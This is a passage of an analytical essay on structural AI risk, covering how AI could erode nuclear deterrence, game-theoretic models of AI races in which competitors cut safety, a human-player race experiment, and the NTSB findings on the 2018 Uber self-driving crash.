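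Real searches would not be independent. A breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine at once, and one good decoy might defeat the system everywhere. In the extreme case, the rival would find all 12 submarines 95% of the time and none of them 5% of the time. The rival would have better odds than with independent searches, but it would still be risking national destruction on a system it could never have fully tested.

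Disabling the command network might not prevent retaliation either. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders died.

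A missile defence system might have to track hundreds of missiles and their decoys, travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy mentioned a cost estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

These are strong reasons for a state at peace not to launch a disarming attack. With the payoffs above, attacking would make sense only if F were greater than 0, the value of peace. But the structural argument is mainly about crises. If a government thinks it has a 50% chance of being attacked anyway, F only has to be greater than −50, and destroying most of the rival's weapons might be enough for that.

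Experts have long disagreed about whether partial success has much value. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons survived, they would do so much damage that destroying the rest would hardly matter. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of US policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If leaders agree with them, AI could lower the threshold for striking first well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

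### What a large lead in AI could change

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He lists six things an attacker has to do:

- stop the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons

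Pimpale argues that these capabilities have been too expensive to build, but that no law of physics rules them out. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. He also expects accurate, low-yield weapons to reduce deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

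His figures only partly support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28–48% of spending, and administration and similar work another 21–22%. If AI made all of that free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest went on production, including parts and physical labour. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too, because much of their price covers design and testing. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

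His missile defence example requires an even bigger change. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would make the two cost the same. Equal costs could still favour the attacker, because its interceptors would face only the missiles that survived its first strike, though cheap decoys would reduce this advantage.

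A state that falls behind in AI could try to keep its deterrent by building more weapons. Schelling worked through an example in which each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target and the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack.

| Defender's missiles | Missiles the attacker needs to reduce them to 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

The attacker has to fire one missile at each target in the first row, two in the second and three in the third. If both sides pay the same for a missile, the defender wins this competition fairly easily. If the attacker pays a tenth as much, the defender would need about 100,000 missiles before the attacker had to spend more than the defender to keep up. On these assumptions, Pimpale is right that a large cost advantage would defeat a simple build-up. The defender would do better to spend its money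 hiding its weapons.

Pimpale and the more sceptical analysts therefore disagree largely about speed. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a "window of vulnerability" could open if one state's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the Navy could not have found them all. A very rapid advance in AI could open a wider window, although armed forces would still need time to build equipment and rehearse an attack.

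### Breaking into networks before a crisis

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's parallel example of cyber operations overlaps with the nuclear one when a cyberattack is meant to disable a rival's command network. An intruder usually has to get into a network well before it needs to use the access. Winter-Levy points out that the victim may discover the intruder and take it for the start of a disarming strike. The intruder can't safely test its software on the real network, so it may frighten the victim without gaining much confidence that the attack would work.

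In March 2026, Winter-Levy still considered it an open question whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. In June, Pimpale pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that had proved able to find software vulnerabilities. He thought an attacker was unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright but might use such flaws to delay or confuse it. Defenders can use the same ability to find their own flaws first, and nuclear command systems are probably among states' best-protected networks. The cybersecurity dilemma can arise even if attackers don't have the overall advantage, because a government that can't tell which side AI will favour may still want to get inside its rival's networks early, in case the rival fixes its vulnerabilities later.

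### Believing that weapons are vulnerable

The threshold formula uses a government's beliefs about its payoffs and the chance of attack. Those beliefs can change its behaviour even if they are wrong, as Van Evera argued about the faith in offensive warfare before 1914. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note, citing Geist and Andrew Lohn, that the mere impression that a rival can locate a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence.

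Real and perceived vulnerability affect the two sides differently. A state that secretly learns to track a rival's submarines is more tempted to strike, but the rival is no more afraid until it finds out. A state that falsely boasts of the same ability frightens its rival but gains nothing itself. AI could make both situations more common, because rivals can see new satellites and underwater sensors but not a better program for analysing existing data. Winter-Levy warned that rivals may not notice such a breakthrough. They may also suspect one that never happened.

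Governments appear to respond to perceived weakness. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they perceive as gaps in deterrence. The New START treaty, which had limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The upgrades are evidence that perceptions matter to nuclear planners, but Kimball does not say that fear of AI-assisted tracking caused them, so they don't show that AI has already changed those perceptions.

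Some ways to restore confidence would be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that advanced AI could easily disarm a nuclear power. But they worry that a government that feared this might give more people the authority to launch, or install a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Winter-Levy adds that driving mobile launchers faster makes crashes more likely. Governments may also have another reason to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The risk of nuclear war could therefore rise even if every state kept its second-strike capability.

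A nuclear rivalry has few participants, so one government's restraint may matter more than one hiker's did on the avalanche slope. If the United States stopped trying to track Chinese submarines, China would have less to fear from it. Schelling found cases where a state gains by giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has no reason to strike first. But this works only if the rival can see the change, and it is easier for a government to show that it has dismantled a missile than to show that it is not running better software on data it already collects.

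### Why insecure states may take more risks with AI

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability affects how it will use AI. A confident state has little reason to put unproven software into its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more to gain from speed and endurance, so it may accept less reliable systems. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted to do this. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, may have a similar cause, because Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and relies more on nuclear ones.

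An algorithm used for early warning of nuclear attack might fail in conditions its engineers had not foreseen, because there is no large set of data on real attacks and they would have to train it on simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system that did not use machine learning mistakenly reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. His judgement mattered a great deal, whatever incentives the two governments had.

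A future officer might trust the machine more. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. Horowitz expects this danger, known as automation bias, to be greatest soon after armed forces adopt a technology, when they tend to overestimate it. Later they may trust it too little, until experience brings their expectations closer to its real performance.

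There are also reasons to expect caution. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders want to control any use of nuclear weapons themselves. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will not use AI for key decisions about nuclear weapons. AI could even make war less likely by detecting a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think, or by letting a small nuclear power keep uncrewed submarines at sea for years. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little experience to test his prediction. Russia's interest in unusual weapons is consistent with it, but Russia is only one country and its interest could have many explanations.

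If he is right, the two questions in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article are about parts of one process. AI that helps one state track its rival's nuclear forces makes the rival less secure. The rival then has a reason to put AI into its own warning and launch systems before engineers have made it reliable. If that software later misclassified a satellite launch as an attack, investigators might call this an accident and ask for better training data. Better data would help, but the rival would still have the same reason to deploy its next system too early.

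## When competition makes it rational to cut safety

The safety–performance trade-off is the speed, capability or profit an actor gives up to make a system safer. A government that rushes unreliable software into its warning system gives up safety for speed, as does a company that shortens its tests to release a product sooner. The trade-off is especially harsh in a technology race, a contest in which arriving first brings an extra reward, because how much an actor loses by delaying depends on its rivals.

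The prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies gave each company only two choices and used invented payoffs. In models of technology races, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up, and the payoffs follow from who wins and whether a disaster results.

### A race for a dangerous prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five rules:

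- Each team has a capability *c*, a number between 0 and some maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

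The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that a company with an *e* of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Nobody in this model wants a disaster, and everyone understands the odds.

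### How far the leader cuts its precautions

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If both took full precautions, the leader would win and there would be no danger. But the follower can make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to go below *s* − Δ to win. Its two options are then worth:

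- letting the leader win: (1 − *e*)*s*
- undercutting the leader: just under *s* − Δ

The follower does better by undercutting if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its victory only if its safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, because its own payoff is *s*. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

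With a lead of 0.3, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, if the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. At 0.6, both options bring the follower 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

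The follower never wins in this example, and the leader cuts its precautions only because the follower could win otherwise. If the teams are level, Δ is 0 and each cuts its precautions below the other's until neither takes any, however small their enmity.

With more teams, the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader. If *e* and µ are both 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A higher µ lowers the risk because differences in capability then matter more than the small advantage a team gains by skipping precautions.

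### What one team's restraint achieves

The model can also be used to test Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that changing one actor's behaviour often makes little difference. If the leader in the race with a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1 binds itself to full safety, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk falls from 70% to about 30%, so one actor's restraint more than halves the danger. The leader would be unlikely to volunteer, however, because its payoff would drop from 0.3 to 0.

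If the follower binds itself to full safety instead, the leader can take full precautions too and the risk disappears. The follower loses nothing by doing this, and with *e* = 0.5 its payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5. However, it may struggle to convince the leader that it will keep its promise.

A third team with the same capability as the follower changes both results. If the follower holds back, the third team takes its place and the risk stays at 70%. If the leader holds back, the other two are equally capable and drop all precautions, so the risk rises to 100%.

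### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

One surprising result in Armstrong and colleagues is that knowledge can be dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the average risk is:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if each team knows both

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two best teams are close in capability.

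This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 in the score gives a 57% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 86% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety again approaches min(1, Δ/*e*). When *m* is low, cutting precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful.

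In this version, public knowledge shows some rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, and shows others that they are close, so they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when *m* is 6.

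They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then has less reason to be careful, since its rival's carelessness may cause the disaster anyway. If both states' precautions count equally and *e* is 1, the level of safety can fall by half.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and America built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show that a state will take risks if it believes it is behind but cannot see its rival's real capability. But the missile counts only show that America hurried, not how much safety it gave up.

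### Rivals who can wait

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology at an uncertain pace. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger.

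In one of their examples, deploying the most powerful version available carries an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying a version one step below carries a 1% risk. A state that is one step behind runs the 11% risk if it deploys its most powerful version now, but only a 1% risk if it first catches up and then deploys an equally powerful version.

A close race can be safer than an unequal one, so safety doesn't always fall as the lead shrinks. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens when enmity is high and the weaker state's existing technology has a reasonable chance of winning. In an unequal race, the weaker state then takes more risks, and the leader may do the same to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If enmity is only moderate, or the weaker state's technology is too poor to win, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

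The same model gives a reason to be careful about partial safety improvements. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful versions if deploying one carries a risk above about 20%, and always deploy them if the risk is below about 17%. Lowering the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk of disaster, though further improvements would reduce it again. These figures describe the least dangerous way that rational states could play the game, so real states might do worse.

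Lower enmity, meaning that competitors care less who wins, never increases the risk in this model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it always reduces the risk unless the race is already safe. The two models differ on the effect of a smaller lead.

### Dividing the same resources among more companies

Adding a team to the original model also adds capability to the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of more resources. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does.

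They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves resources from safety to speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Below that size, the expected payoff is positive.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the same critical size. A policy that changes companies' resources could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

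### Does a greater shared danger stop a race?

Two recent models give opposite answers on whether a bad enough catastrophe, one that would ruin everyone, would deter companies or states from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents the first, which dates from December 2025, and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter them.

A simplified version shows why. Let *p* be the probability that AGI ends in ruin, whoever deploys it. Let V be the value of deploying it first and D the cost of ruin to each player. Coming second is worth nothing. The expected payoffs are:

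- deploying first: (1 − *p*)V − *p*D
- coming second: −*p*D

The difference between deploying first and coming second is (1 − *p*)V, so D cancels out. If V is 100, *p* is 20% and D is 1,000, deploying first is worth −120 and coming second −200. Being first is therefore better by 80 for each player, and this would be the same if D were a million. Yet both players would prefer that nobody deployed AGI, which would be worth 0.

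Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the simplified version, it covers every prize below 250 if D is 1,000, and every prize below 500 if D is 2,000.

D cancels out only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a player waits. Suppose instead that if one player waits, *p* falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because its rival then feels less hurried. Waiting is now worth −0.1D and deploying 80 − 0.2D, so the player waits if the catastrophe is large enough, with D above 800.

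Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which slowing down can have this kind of effect. The paper came out in September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. Each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), can change it at any time, and can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within the level safety research has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits.

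A comparison of two strategies shows when restraint is worthwhile. The companies start level with each other and with safety research. They can race together at full speed, or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises, and falls at a lower rate β as its rival's rises. If both race, profits grow at α − β, and if both pace themselves, at *g*(α − β). In the simplest case, racing also carries a constant hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster would strike. Pacing is then at least as good for both if:

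λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed. If both paced instead, profits would grow by 5% a year. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so it is the worse choice for both if the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a better joint result is not enough, because each company must also lose by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the state of safety research, and that neither company would want to abandon at any point. They find three ranges:

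- If the hazard is low, the companies race.
- At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can last.
- If the hazard is high, pacing can last and racing cannot.

When the hazard is high enough, companies have no reason to race, because the speed of the more advanced company determines the danger to both. If one company pauses, the other takes the lead and will then want to slow down too, to limit the danger. The company that paused first can count on this without trusting its rival's good intentions.

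The opposite conclusions come from different assumptions:

| Assumption | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's behaviour | It accelerates by default. | It sees the other company's progress and responds. |
| The decision | A player deploys AGI and cannot take it back. | A company can change its speed at any time. |
| Coming second | It is worth almost nothing. | It lowers profits, but the company stays in business. |
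| The effect of waiting | It gives no protection from a rival's mistake. | Safety research can catch up. |

The rival's response matters most, as Tan recognises, because the cancellation fails if waiting changes what the rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier used a model to show that a large enough shared harm could make mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since players in their model decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, while in Tan's the race is already under way. The results are therefore compatible. A great danger can restrain companies that watch and respond to each other, but much less so once each assumes that the other will deploy anyway.

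Some of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions favour restraint. Safety research advances without either company having to take staff or computers away from other work, and there are only two companies. When Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before a company's private progress became visible, pacing was harder to sustain, because a company could build a larger lead before its rival could react. Even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the companies could, racing would still be a possible result at low hazards.

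The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### How strong would the contest have to be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the motive to race into three parts. The November 2026 model follows three AI companies from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

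In the main scenario, racing companies spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, before a company accepted it. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H), so H is about 1.39 when the probability is 75%. A racing company accepts another month only if the delay lowers H by at least about 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3%.

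| Reason to go faster | Reduction in hazard it requires, per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting: the company prefers to receive its payoff sooner. | 0.25% |
| Hazard imposed on others: the company counts only a third of the danger it adds. | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize: arriving earlier improves its chance of winning. | 7.5% |

With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a sensitivity κ of the odds of winning to arrival time, and a share π of the industry's value that goes to the winner, the sum is:

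*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The main scenario uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a company that arrives a year before a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

The contest looks overwhelmingly important because Gan assumed that companies would spend half their computing power on research, then made the contest strong enough to explain it. The 7.5% is whatever discounting and the hazard to others left unexplained. It shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies behaved this way, not how strong it is. The 75% is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

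The contest's share of the danger is harder to determine than its share of the motive to cut safety. Removing only the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing only the hazard that companies impose on each other lowers it to 33%. These reductions overlap because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives more weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

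The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%, so the hazard imposed on others accounts for most of the difference.

Gan also calculates that if one of the three companies cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is a substantial reduction, but only 27% of the reduction from applying the rule to all three. The third premise of the structural argument is roughly right in this case, though "almost unchanged" would be too strong.

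As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, competitors offset part of any improvement in safety. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%. If the companies also had to follow a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

### An experiment with human players

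All these results concern rational players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

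A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe move, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, for example, five unsafe moves in nine rounds led to a 50% risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

The temptation to move unsafely was strong, because a single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize against someone who always moved safely. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carried a risk of about 7%. If both players always moved unsafely, they tied and each faced the full 60% risk. They would also have tied, without any risk, if both had always moved safely.

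The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. This group behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. A figure caption reports more unsafe moves at the higher risks, while the discussion and the signs of the statistical results indicate fewer.

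The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for them. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In a regression without interactions between the variables, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe move to about 70%. The effect was weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

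The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind made more unsafe moves mainly when both players had moved safely in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players who had just moved unsafely tended to make fewer unsafe moves when they were behind. Each move also depended on the whole history of the race, so these patterns do not prove that an opponent's move or a player's position caused the next choice.

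The experiment cannot show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant faced the same competition, with one rival and the same prize. Without a group that played alone, or one that competed for a smaller prize, nobody can tell how many of the unsafe moves were due to the race and how many to the higher immediate pay.

The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk. Stafford and colleagues found that their two main results still held in a version where disasters mostly hurt the state that caused them, so a game with private risk can be relevant to a race. But such a game leaves out the danger players pose to each other, and it cannot show whether a greater shared danger would make them stop. To test that, researchers would have to let one player's setback ruin both, and vary the size of the loss and the reward for coming first.

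## Cutting safety in practice, from the 2018 Uber crash to today's AI developers

Models of races can show that competition gives people a reason to cut safety, but showing that it caused a particular decision requires evidence of what the people involved knew and wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, which investigators and journalists have described in unusual detail.

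At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Uber's self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo on which Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which came out nine months after the Lawfare article.

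### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects. |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, but did not expect her to enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 | It went back to "other" and planned to steer around her. |
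| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, judged a collision imminent and held back emergency braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel. |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started again as if she were a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

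Uber had also limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within the limits. Otherwise it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

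A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, starting at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² over that distance, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 18 mph

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the software had skipped the one-second wait but kept its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The wait made little difference compared with the software's late recognition of the danger and its limit on braking.

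### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave the NTSB two technical reasons for this. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

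Volvo's system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy, and an ordinary 2017 Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

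Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written that the car detected Herzberg early enough for "the emergency braking system" to prevent a crash, but that engineers had turned the system off. The final report distinguishes two systems. Uber's own software recognised the danger too late to stop the car within its limits. Volvo's system might have stopped the car in time, but the companies had disabled it because it was incompatible with Uber's.

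Uber solved both technical problems by December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system would have priority. The incompatibility was therefore real but fixable, and the NTSB does not explain why Uber did not fix it before the crash.

### One operator and no permit

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

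But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Such complacency is predictable, and Uber had weakened its defences against it.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on how the software behaved. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the notes easier to take and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. This is the clearest safety–performance trade-off in the case. The same staff could supervise up to twice as many hours of driving, but there was no second person to notice if the operator was looking at a phone or had missed a pedestrian.

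Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones and dismissed nine of them. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

Unlike California, Arizona did not require companies to get a permit to test self-driving cars with an operator inside. The NTSB found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash, as did Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

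The NTSB does not list competitive pressure among the causes or contributing factors, and does not discuss it. This is only weak evidence that the pressure was absent, because the investigators concentrated on what Uber had failed to do. A poor safety culture could result from pressure to catch up with rivals or from managers who had never thought much about safety.

### What the press reports support

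Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had only earlier accounts to rely on, wrote that engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors. They added that the engineers felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects. They argued that hiring more or better engineers might have helped, but that career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

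Part of this account matches a late 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Managers were planning to take the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride around April 2018, and they also wanted to hold a big public demonstration. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride at that demonstration.

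Two days later, several engineers announced in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber later told the NTSB something similar about false alarms. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

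The timing suggests that the demonstration may have influenced the engineers. Business Insider's sources did not say that these engineers feared looking worse than competitors, so the motive most important to a structural reading has the least support. Whatever their motive, the engineers decided to rely on the operator's alertness soon after Uber had removed the second operator.

### Career, company and market incentives

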